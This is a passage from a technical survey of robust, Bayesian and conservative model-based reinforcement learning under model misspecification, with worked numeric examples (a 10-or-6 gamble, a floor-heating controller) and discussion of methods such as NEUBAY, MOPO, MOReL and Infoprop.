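| Swap the two buttons before any press | 24.9 |
| Swap the two buttons once, at the start | 49.3 |

In the first case, both buttons heat the cellar. In the second, the policy can press at random and be right half the time, but it can't learn anything from past presses. Trying a button and remembering the result is worthwhile only in the third case. The Bellman equation above corresponds to the first case. The second corresponds to a version of the equation that allows random actions and treats errors as independent across states but not across actions.

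Nilim and El Ghaoui would have preferred an adversary who must keep to one model. A set of probabilities is easier to estimate if they stay constant, but the resulting problem seemed hard to solve. They therefore built the set as if the probabilities were constant, then let the adversary change them at every step. The resulting guarantee is valid but can be far too low.

### Looser sets and their cost

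Grand-Clément proves that a Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case value for all rewards, discounts and starting states only if the set of models, together with all mixtures of its members, is rectangular. For a general set, even computing the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Ou and Bi (2024) review the field in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* and give another proof that the non-rectangular problem is NP-hard.

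One way to weaken the adversary is to limit how often it can act. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the transitions follow the best estimate except on at most $k$ occasions. Suppose the policy faces the 10-or-6 choice 20 times, $p$ is normally 0.7, and the adversary can lower it to 0.5 three times. Always gambling then guarantees an expected total of $140 - 3\times 2 = 134$. If the adversary had no limit, the policy would choose the safe option every time and get 120. A program can solve the general problem by making $k+1$ copies of every state, one for each number of deviations so far, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to $k$. The policy then has to know how many deviations have occurred, but Grand-Clément points out that someone who sees only the resulting states usually cannot tell.

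Another approach derives all the errors from a few shared causes. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes sets in which errors are related across some of the states and the Bellman approach still works. These sets do not solve the valve problem. Grand-Clément shows that, when rewards do not depend on the next state, a policy's worst case over such a set equals its worst case over a larger rectangular one, so relating the errors in this way does not weaken the adversary.

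For sets that link errors, the available methods are slower or less certain. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists algorithms that improve a policy in small steps and find its exact worst case, but they require considerable computation. It also lists one family of linked sets for which evaluating a policy is fast. Fast evaluation doesn't guarantee fast training, however. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a problem in which evaluating a policy is fast but finding the best one is NP-hard, and training by small improvements can get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

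Another option is to keep the same set of models but minimize the policy's largest regret. A policy's regret under a model is how much less return it gets than the best policy for that model. With $p$ between 0.5 and 0.9, the gamble's largest regret is 1 (when $p$ is 0.5) and the safe action's is 3 (when $p$ is 0.9), so minimizing the largest regret means choosing the gamble. That seems a more sensible answer here, but *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing regret over many steps is NP-hard even for rectangular sets.

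### Choosing the size of the set

If the uncertainty comes from limited data, statistics gives a natural size. Nilim and El Ghaoui include every distribution that explains the observations nearly as well as the best one does. Let $f_j$ be the share of past trials that ended in outcome $j$. A distribution $p$ belongs to the set if

$$D(f\,\|\,p) = \sum_j f_j \ln\frac{f_j}{p_j} \;\le\; c.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. With two outcomes and $n$ trials, $c = 1.92/n$ gives a set that contains the true $p$ about 95% of the time. If 70% of past gambles succeeded, the robust choice depends on how many there were:

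| Past gambles | Lowest $p$ in the set | Gamble's worst average | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 | 4.8 | Safe |
| 100 | 0.61 | 6.1 | Gamble |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 6.7 | Gamble |

If a set built this way contains the true model with 95% probability, the policy's real expected return is at least the computed worst case with at least 95% probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, develops this approach for a recorded history of states and actions.

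The guarantee requires the set to contain the true model for every state and action. In a task with 1,000 state-action pairs, each pair's range must be correct with a probability of about 99.995% for all 1,000 to be correct with a probability of 95%. That makes each range about twice as wide as a 95% range for a single pair.

More data does not protect against misspecification. If the heating model without a sun term were fitted to years of winter records, the set of plausible models would be tiny, and the spring day would fall far outside their predictions. When the model may lack something important, the range of plausible models should instead be based on its residuals on held-out data.

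Turning residuals into a set also takes some care. In the heating model, half-hourly errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and simply add up. If the set allows every error to lie anywhere within ±0.2 °C, which covers about 95% of them, a rectangular adversary can push the temperature off by 9.6 °C over 48 steps. That is about the right 95% range for the total if the real error stays the same all day. If errors are independent from step to step, the right range is only ±1.4 °C, and the adversary is about seven times too strong. Nilim and El Ghaoui similarly say that giving each transition probability its own interval can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

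A set that is too small gives false assurance. If a builder allows an error of 0.05 and the true $p$ is 0.5, the policy gambles on a supposed guarantee of averaging at least 6.5, but it averages 5. A set that is too large makes the policy too cautious to be useful. If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the policy would never gamble, whatever the forecast. When neither data nor residuals settle the size, the builder has to choose a level of caution and state it. The builder can train policies for several sizes and compare their average and worst returns in models held back from training, so that the owner can see how much average return is lost at each level of caution.

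### Charging for distance from a reference model

An uncertainty set has a hard edge. A model just inside it counts fully and a model just outside doesn't count at all, although the evidence for the two is almost the same. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent replaced the edge with a charge. Their adversary may choose any distribution $p$ but pays for moving away from a reference model $q$:

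$$\min_{p}\;\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}_p[\text{reward}] + \theta\, D(p\,\|\,q)\,\Big\}.$$

The number $\theta$ is the price of a unit of divergence. A high price means that we trust the reference model, and a low one means that we fear it is wrong. With a reference probability of 0.7, the 10-or-6 choice comes out as follows:

| Price $\theta$ | $p$ that the adversary picks | Value of the gamble | Choice |
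|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 6.89 | Gamble |
| 20 | 0.59 | 6.44 | Gamble |
| 10 | 0.46 | 5.84 | Safe |
| 5 | 0.24 | 4.65 | Safe |

The switch happens at a penalty of about 11.5. The penalty has no obvious value, so Hansen and Sargent look at how easily data could distinguish the adversary's model from the reference. At a penalty of 20, the adversary picks 0.59, and a statistical test based on 100 past gambles would confuse that with 0.7 about 12% of the time, so it is reasonable to worry about such a model. With 1,000 past gambles, the test would almost never confuse them, so a penalty of 20 would be too cautious.

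Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and two co-authors later combined the charge with a set, in work aimed directly at misspecification. They start from a set $Q$ of models that somebody has good reason to propose, and suspect that none of them is exactly right. The adversary can use any model in $Q$ for free and pays only for the distance to the nearest one:

$$\min_{p}\;\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}_p[\text{reward}] + \theta \min_{q\in Q} D(p\,\|\,q)\,\Big\}.$$

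If $Q$ contains every $p$ from 0.65 to 0.75, the ordinary robust method values the gamble at 6.5 and chooses it. Allowing models outside the set, with a penalty of 20, lowers the value to 5.91, so the safe action is chosen instead. This separates uncertainty about which proposed model is right from the possibility that all of them are wrong, which a single set combines.

The penalty still depends on the probabilities the reference model assigns. Suppose the heating model without a sun term has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 100 watts. On the spring day it is wrong by 840 watts, a shift of 8.4 standard deviations, so the divergence is $8.4^2/2 \approx 35$. The adversary would choose the true model only if that lowered the reward by more than 35 times the penalty per unit of divergence. The method is well suited to many small errors that are hard to detect, but the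 penalty can be too high for the adversary to choose a model that includes a large missing effect.

### An adversary among learned models

Tasks that use neural-network policies have too many states for an exact Bellman calculation, so researchers approximate the adversary in training. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, used an ensemble of three learned models. At each step of a rollout, the policy chooses an action, and a second network then chooses which model predicts what happens next. The policy learns to raise the return, while the second network learns to lower it. The method alternates between collecting real data, refitting the models and training both networks.

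Foffano tested this on three simulated tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. In the last two, each round used 1,000 real steps and 20,000 predicted ones, with rollouts of up to 300 steps for the pole and 200 for the pendulum. Foffano also varied how often a random choice replaced the adversary's, from never (the full adversary) to always (ordinary training on an ensemble). This helps to separate the effect of the adversary from that of having three models. According to the thesis, the policies were more robust to model errors and did better than policies trained as if the learned model were correct.

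This adversary is rectangular because it can switch models at every step, producing a day that none of the three would predict. It is still limited to what the three models contain, so if none of them has a sun term, it cannot make the policy prepare for sunshine. RAMBO, a method that Marc Rigter and colleagues introduced in 2022 for learning from a fixed dataset, loosens this limit by training the model to lower the policy's return while still fitting the recorded data. The adversary can then produce errors that no ensemble member made, mostly where there are few data to rule them out.

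### What caution gives up

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues that conservative training can lower average performance and stop a policy from adapting. It treats subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward as a soft form of robustness. In a simple test with two options, an agent with a large enough penalty never tried the option missing from its data, even when that option was better.

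The 10-or-6 choice shows why such a policy doesn't correct itself. Suppose $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and stays fixed for 20 choices. In the worst model, each gamble earns 1 less on average than the safe option, so the robust policy never gambles and never learns what $p$ is. It gets 120 whatever the truth. A policy that gambles five times and continues only after at least four successes averages 112 if $p$ is 0.5, which is 8 less than the robust policy, and 176 if $p$ is 0.9, which is 56 more. Most owners would risk losing the 8 for a chance at the 56, but that gain doesn't count toward the worst-case objective.

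The case for caution is stronger when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose the first failed gamble in the example ends the run, as a crash would for a drone, and all later rewards are lost. Always gambling then averages only 79, even if $p$ is 0.9. A policy optimized for $p = 0.9$ would play safe 16 times and gamble only on its last four choices, when few later rewards are at risk. It would average 127. The robust policy earns 120, so it gives up only 7, compared with 60 when mistakes were reversible and the policy optimized for $p = 0.9$ would have earned 180.

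However, the robust policy is only as safe as its set of models and its reward. If the set leaves out the model in which the drone crashes, or if the reward counts a crash as just another loss of 10, the worst case it is trained for will not include the crash.

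## Training on a belief over many models

A Bayesian policy maximizes its average return over all its models, weighted by their probabilities, whereas a robust policy prepares for the worst model, however unlikely that model is. The Bayesian policy's probabilities change as it observes the results of its actions, so it can gain by trying an action partly to find out which model is right.

### The belief as part of the state

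In one version of the 10-or-6 choice, $p$ is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability, and stays the same for 20 choices. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 after each success and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after each failure. If the first gamble fails, the probability that $p$ is 0.9 drops from 1/2 to 1/6, and another gamble would average only 5.67. With one choice left, the policy should take the safe 6. With 19 left, it should gamble again. That gamble averages 0.33 less than the safe 6, but if $p$ is 0.9, giving up gambling now would lose an average of 3 at every remaining choice. Over the 19 choices, gambling again and switching to the safe 6 at the right time earns about 5.3 more on average than always taking the safe 6.

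So the best action depends on the belief, meaning the current probabilities of the models, as well as on the physical state. Michael Duff built this into the decision process itself in his 2002 thesis. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, presents the result as the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, whose state is the physical state $s$ together with the belief $b$. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its Bellman equation:

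$$V(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V(s',b') \Big].$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,b,a)$ is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by the belief, and $b'$ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the new state. Because the equation computes future value at the updated belief, it correctly accounts for the value of information, and no separate exploration bonus is needed.

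For the 20 choices, solving the equation gives a simple policy. It gambles at first and gives up after a second failure unless at least one gamble has succeeded. After a third failure it needs at least four successes to go on, after a fourth it needs eight, and after a fifth eleven. Its average total is close to what somebody who knew $p$ would get:

| Policy | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
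| Always safe (the robust choice) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Always gamble | 100 | 180 | 140 |
| Gamble five times, then go on only after at least four successes | 112 | 176 | 144 |
| Bayes-optimal | 113.6 | 178.5 | 146 |
| Knows $p$ from the start | 120 | 180 | 150 |

This calculation has only 210 possible beliefs, one for each combination of successes and failures. In a task with 10 states and two actions where any transition is possible, the belief is a table of 200 counts. According to *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the enlarged state space is exponentially larger than the original, so exact solutions are infeasible for almost any real task.

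### Memory in place of Bayes' rule

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) call the same idea the epistemic POMDP in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the policy cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is which model was drawn from the belief at the start of the episode. That model stays fixed until the episode ends, and the policy sees the states it produces. If the belief is well specified, a policy's average return in this process equals its expected return in the real world.

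Domain randomization with one draw per episode matches this description, and the range of simulators is the belief. Training a policy with memory this way therefore approximates the Bayes-optimal policy without computing a belief. In the 20-choice example, the memory only has to hold the numbers of successes and failures, and a network can't reach 146 without keeping track of them in some form. The result is approximate because training may produce a worse policy than the optimum, and a hand-picked range of simulators may not reflect the evidence.

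Memory can help a policy even when its current observation seems to contain all the information it needs. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a picture. Each wrong guess gave a reward of −1, and the agent kept guessing until it was right. It learned to label the training pictures correctly on the first guess. On a new picture it sometimes guessed wrong, then repeated the same answer at every step because the picture had not changed. An agent that tried each label in turn, from most to least confident, had the same training score and did much better on new pictures. Although the picture determined the answer, training had left the agent unsure how to read it, so remembering which guesses were wrong helped it find the right label.

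### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues applied this approach to offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record and cannot act in the real system until training is over. They call their method NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian", because it is neither pessimistic nor optimistic about actions missing from the record.

They introduce the approach with two slot machines, A and B. Machine A pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the training data contains only plays of A. An ensemble of reward models trained on this data agreed closely about A but disagreed roughly ten times as much about B. One agent subtracted a penalty proportional to the disagreement from its predicted rewards. With a large enough penalty, it played A for all 100 rounds of every test, however good B was. The Bayesian agent, which had a memory and no penalty, tried B for a while and then stayed with whichever machine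 seemed better. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when B was worse than A and much more when B was better.

The models had no data on B, so their predictions for it can only have differed because of how each network happened to extrapolate. In this test the predictions fell on both sides of 0.5, which made B worth trying. If they had all been low, the Bayesian agent would have ignored B too.

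For larger tasks, NEUBAY trains 100 networks on the record and treats each as an equally probable model of the world. Each rollout draws one network and keeps it throughout, whereas many earlier methods switch networks at every step. The size of the ensemble matters: on 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, the average score fell from 80.1 with 100 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five. (A score of 100 is roughly that of an expert.)

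The rollouts are unusually long. Earlier methods mostly stop after 1 to 20 steps to limit the build-up of model error, but something then has to stand in for the rest of the episode. Training aims at the value

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat Q,$$

where the $\hat r$ are the rewards predicted during an $H$-step rollout and $\hat Q$ is another network's estimate of everything after it. Such estimates tend to be far too high for actions missing from the record. Conservative methods hold them down with penalties. NEUBAY instead makes them count for less by increasing $H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma^H$ is 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. On one dataset for a simulated one-legged hopper, rollouts fixed at 10 steps gave a score of 3.2 and rollouts of 256 steps gave 115.8.

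Long rollouts need a model whose predictions don't grow without bound. Ni and colleagues normalize the signals inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step, so the total movement grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without this limit, predictions in one task diverged after about ten steps. Predictions that stay within the limit can still be wrong. They also end a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

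NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. How well it did depended strongly on the data:

| Kind of record | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best | Example: NEUBAY against the best earlier model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor behaviour | 11 | 5 | Two-legged walker, random actions: 34.1 against 27.9 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 | Hopper, data from a policy's whole training: 110.6 against 109.9 |
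| Medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 | Hopper, data from one mediocre policy: 54.2 against 110.8 |

"Among the best" here means that a statistical test could not distinguish NEUBAY's score from the top score. NEUBAY's average score was close to that of the best conservative method on the 12 walking and running datasets (80.1 against 83.6), but far lower on six datasets in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze (28.9 against 64.9). The maze robot gets no reward until it reaches the goal, and in the larger mazes it often stayed near the start.

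These scores are weaker evidence of learning during an episode than they look. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, so that it could not learn during an episode, the walking and running average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the average on a second set of nine such datasets rose slightly. But in the four mazes where NEUBAY scored at all, removing memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3. In most of the other tasks, a single observation may be enough to tell the models apart. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that existing benchmarks rarely test whether a policy improves through interaction.

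Caution can still help. On the narrow hopper data, adding a moderate penalty for disagreement to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the walking and running tasks, a small penalty left its average score almost unchanged, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. The right size varied from task to task. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings separately for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment. This is common practice on these benchmarks, but it isn't possible for someone who has only recorded data.

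### A confident wrong belief

Ni and colleagues also prove that in some problems the Bayes-optimal policy beats the robust one by a definite margin. The proof assumes that the belief gives the true model some probability. The 10-or-6 choice shows what can happen when it gives none.

Suppose the agent considers only $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.7$, equally likely at first, and the truth is 0.55. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. A thousand observed gambles will include about 550 successes and 450 failures, which puts the odds at $(7/3)^{100}$, or about $10^{37}$ to 1. The agent is now practically certain that $p = 0.7$, so it values the gamble at 7 and takes it every time, although the gamble is worth 5.5 and the safe action is worth 6.

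The data are clear evidence against $p = 0.7$. If $p$ were 0.7, a thousand gambles would give 700 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 14.5, so 550 is ten standard deviations too low. But Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, so a model that explains the data terribly will still get the most probability if the others explain it even worse. A builder therefore has to compare predictions with outcomes separately.

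Robert Berk proved the general result in 1966. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states it, the belief concentrates on the candidates that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. In the example, the divergence is 0.05 for the candidate 0.7 and 0.13 for the candidate 0.3. The candidate with the smallest divergence may not lead to the best action. Here 0.7 is closer whenever the true $p$ is above 0.5, but gambling is the better choice only when $p$ is above 0.6. If $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.6, more data make the agent more certain of the wrong choice.

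In a control task, the closest model can also depend on the policy. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to agents whose actions affect what they observe, and finds that the belief concentrates on the models closest to the truth for the actions taken so far. Suppose a heating model assumes that heat rises in proportion to the valve opening, although the real flow levels off as the valve opens. A steep line will fit the data from a policy that usually opens the valves a little, and a shallow line will fit the data from one that usually opens them fully. Retraining the policy can therefore change which line fits best, so a belief that had settled can become wrong again.

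The belief may not even settle on the closest model in any reasonable time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to data scattered around a flat line. Half of the points lay exactly on the line, but every candidate model assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. The simplest candidate, a flat line, was the closest to the truth, but as the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted badly. The theorems that guarantee convergence require stronger conditions than many users suppose.

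### Repairs and their limits

One repair is to let each observation count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1, called the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid y) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)^{\eta}.$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $\eta = 0$ the data have no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ from the data with a method they call SafeBayes. In one of their examples, SafeBayes set $\eta$ to about 0.4, and the predictions became good again. When the model was correct, it did about as well as ordinary Bayes.

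Tempering helps little with the gamble, though. With $\eta = 0.4$, the odds after a thousand gambles are still about $10^{15}$ to 1. With $\eta = 0.01$ they are only 7 to 3, so the agent values the gamble at 5.8 and correctly plays safe, but after ten thousand gambles it will be nearly certain of 0.7 again. Tempering can slow the move towards a wrong model, and it can help when a belief fails to concentrate, but it can't add a value of $p$ that was not among the candidates.

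Generalised posteriors replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, such as one that gives a few extreme observations less influence. Jewson points out that when all the candidate models are wrong, the new measure usually changes which one is "closest", and that its scale is arbitrary. Doubling the measure changes how certain the result looks but not which parameters fit best, so the user still has to calibrate the uncertainty. For the gamble, squared error and the likelihood favour the same model, because 0.55 is nearer to 0.7 than to 0.3.

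An explicit discrepancy term adds the missing candidates. Suppose the true chance of success is $\theta + \delta$, where $\theta$ is 0.3 or 0.7 and the discrepancy $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. After a thousand gambles, the estimate of $\theta + \delta$ is about 0.55, give or take 0.02, and the agent chooses the safe option. In training, a program can draw one discrepancy per rollout and hold it fixed, so that a policy with memory learns to estimate it from the first few steps. The builder still has to decide how large the discrepancy may be and how it varies with the conditions. In conditions unlike those on record, such as the heating models' spring day, the term can only widen the uncertainty.

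The remaining repair is to have the policy maximize its average return over the worst part of the belief instead of all of it. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines one such objective, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), as the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of the models, weighted by belief. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian objective, and as $\alpha$ shrinks it approaches the robust one. If $p$ is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, a single gamble is worth 7 at $\alpha = 1$, 6.3 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.5, so the policy switches to the safe action once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.67. With 20 choices, the Bayes-optimal policy remains better than playing safe down to an $\alpha$ of about 0.56, because it can stop after bad results and so loses less if the model is bad. Even a fairly cautious owner can therefore let it experiment.

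Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes apply CVaR to the total return in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which guards against bad luck as well as bad models. They turn the problem into a game against an adversary and solve it approximately by searching a tree of possible futures. In their experiments, this clearly beat the methods they compared it with. Guarding against bad luck can make the policy cautious even when there is no model error. If $p$ is known to be 0.7, the worst half of a single gamble's outcomes still averages only 4, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ this version plays safe.

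Aversion to bad models makes an agent cautious only while its belief still gives those models some probability. Once the agent is certain of 0.7, the worst half of its belief is also 0.7, so CVaR over models still values the gamble at 7. A builder who suspects misspecification therefore has to keep the belief wide, with a discrepancy term or a minimum probability for each candidate, before choosing how cautious the agent should be under that belief.

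### When each choice does better

Except where noted, the figures in this comparison are for the 10-or-6 choice.

| Situation | Better choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can learn over many choices and recover from mistakes | Bayesian | $p$ is 0.5 or 0.9, 20 choices: the Bayesian policy averages 146 and the robust one 120 |
| There is only one choice | Bayesian for the average, robust for a guarantee | The gamble averages 7, but only 5 if $p$ is 0.5; the safe action pays 6 |
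| A failure ends the run, and the models include this | Almost equal | The Bayesian policy gambles only on the last of 20 choices and averages 121; the robust one gets 120 |
| The record lacks good actions, and trying new ones is safe | Bayesian | The heavily penalized agent never plays machine B, even when B is better |
| The record covers a narrow range of behaviour | Often a conservative method | NEUBAY was among the best on 3 of 15 such datasets |
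| The belief has settled on a model that is too optimistic | Robust, if its set still includes models at least as bad as the truth | Candidates 0.3 and 0.7, truth 0.55: the Bayesian policy averages 5.5 and the robust one gets 6 |
| All the models lack the same important effect | Neither | Heating models without a sun term overheat the house in spring under either method |

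## Keeping a policy where its learned model is reliable

Conservative methods, which often did better than NEUBAY on narrow records, use a single number, $u(s,a)$, for how uncertain the learned model is about the result of action $a$ in state $s$. They don't need an uncertainty set or a belief over models. The number is usually the disagreement within an ensemble. Training then penalizes uncertain steps or leaves them out, so the policy mostly stays where the model has data.

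### One rollout under three methods

The simplest method subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train the policy on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of uncertainty.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a threshold $h$ instead. They add a state called HALT, which a rollout can never leave and where every step brings a penalty $-\kappa$. The model's prediction $\hat P$ applies only to steps below the threshold:

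$$\hat P_{p}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ for } s' = \text{HALT} & \text{if } u(s,a) > h \text{ or } s = \text{HALT} \\ \hat P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In their experiments, the program ended the rollout at the first step above the threshold and gave it one large negative reward.

A program can also stop the rollout there without applying a penalty. It keeps the earlier steps as training data and uses a value network to estimate the return from that point on, as $\hat Q$ does in NEUBAY's target.

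Suppose a heating policy opens all the valves at once, which the old thermostat never did. The model predicts five steps, and by the fourth its networks disagree by a full degree:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (°C) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | |
| Predicted reward | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 38 |
| MOPO, $\lambda$ = 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 24 |
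| MOReL, $h$ = 0.5, penalty of 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −20 | – | −2 |
| Stopped at $h$ = 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | – | – | 18 plus an estimate |

A policy that keeps to the old routine earns 6 per step, with a disagreement of 0.1 throughout. Without any safeguard, training selects the new policy, which scores 38 to the old routine's 30. Under MOPO the old routine scores higher, 27.5 to 24, but only because $\lambda$ is above about 3.5. Under MOReL it scores 30 to the new policy's −2. If the rollout simply stops, the result depends on the value network's estimate for the last two steps. An estimate of 12 makes the policies equal, and an estimate of 20 brings the new policy back to 38.

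*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that stopping a rollout and counting no reward afterwards is equivalent to entering a HALT state with a reward of zero. Every reward in the floor-heating task is a penalty, so HALT would be the best state in the model, and the policy would learn to seek out unfamiliar states. Kidambi and colleagues avoid this by setting the HALT reward well below the lowest reward in the record.

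MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps if they lead to enough reward. Yu and colleagues took a record of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 on the new reward. A policy trained in the model without a penalty averaged 2,971, and one trained with MOPO averaged 4,017.

Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, keep every step and its reward but give uncertain steps less weight in training. A step with uncertainty $u$ gets weight $1/(u+1)$, so in the example the weights would fall from 0.91 to 0.42. They prove that such weights do not change the values that training converges to, so weighting reduces the disruption from noisy predictions but does not correct a model that is consistently too optimistic about places without real data. Their agent kept collecting real data and solved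 8 of 14 humanoid-robot tasks, compared with 5 for the best competing method.

### What a penalty can guarantee

MOPO's penalty comes from an exact formula for how much a model overrates a policy. Let $G(s,a)$ be the average true value of the next state that the model predicts, minus the average true value of the next state that the world produces. Then

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

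where the average runs over rollouts in the model. If $\lambda u$ is at least $\gamma |G|$ at every step, the penalties add up to at least the overestimate, so a policy's penalized return is never higher than its real return. The policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalized return then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi\,\big[\,J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\,\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted total of the uncertainty that $\pi$ encounters in the model. The factor is 2 because the model may score a good policy too low, and the penalty then lowers that score further. The policy that produced the record should encounter little uncertainty, so $\hat\pi$ should be at least nearly as good as that policy.

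The guarantee requires a very large penalty for model error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $u$ is the share of probability that the model misplaces, the penalty weight $\lambda$ has to be $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Misplacing 1% of the probability then reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum for a step. Nobody can measure the misplaced share, so in practice people use a proxy for $u$ and tune $\lambda$.

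The choice of stand-in varies. For MOPO, Yu and colleagues used the largest noise level that any of their networks predicted, although the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the measure as ensemble disagreement. The noise measure would penalize the gamble in the 10-or-6 choice even if $p$ were known exactly.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well six such measures tracked the model's real error. They trained policies without a penalty, picked the ones whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their rollouts in the true simulator. A measure that combines disagreement with predicted noise was the best or nearly the best in every test. On data from other policies, its rank correlation with the error was about 0.8 for both a simulated cheetah and a one-legged hopper. In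 the replayed rollouts, the correlation was still 0.79 for the hopper but fell to 0.61 for the cheetah, so for the cheetah the measure was less informative about the policies that most needed a penalty. Two of the other measures had almost no correlation with the model's error on the cheetah.

Even imperfect penalties usually help. On 11 of 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running, MOPO had a higher average score than the same method without a penalty, though scores varied widely between training runs. On the other, a hopper dataset that included expert data, the penalty lowered the score from 56 to 24. MOReL averaged 64 across the 12 datasets and MOPO 37, but Kidambi and colleagues chose some of MOReL's settings by running policies in the real environment. On three of four tasks, policies they trained in a model without any safeguard improved at first and then got worse after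 a few hundred updates, while MOReL's kept improving or held steady.

### Infoprop

A threshold on single steps does not catch small errors that add up. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) describes Infoprop, a method from RWTH Aachen University that also limits the accumulated error. It starts from an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The variances represent randomness in the world, and the differences between the means represent uncertainty about the model. Ordinary rollouts pick a random network at every step, so they include both kinds of variation, and the predicted states spread out more than real ones would.

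Infoprop separates the two. It combines the networks into one average $\bar\mu$ and one variance $\bar\Sigma$ for the world's randomness, and it computes the variance $\Sigma^\Delta$ of the networks' averages around $\bar\mu$. It then draws a prediction $\hat s$ in the ordinary way and pulls it towards the average:

$$\tilde\mu = \bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu), \qquad K = \frac{\bar\Sigma}{\bar\Sigma + \Sigma^\Delta}.$$

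The next state in the rollout is a random draw around $\tilde\mu$ with variance $(1-K)\bar\Sigma$. Suppose the real randomness in a room's temperature has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C:

| | Networks differ by 0.1 °C | Networks differ by 0.3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A draw 0.5 °C above the average moves to | 0.45 °C above | 0.25 °C above |
| Remaining standard deviation | 0.09 °C | 0.21 °C |
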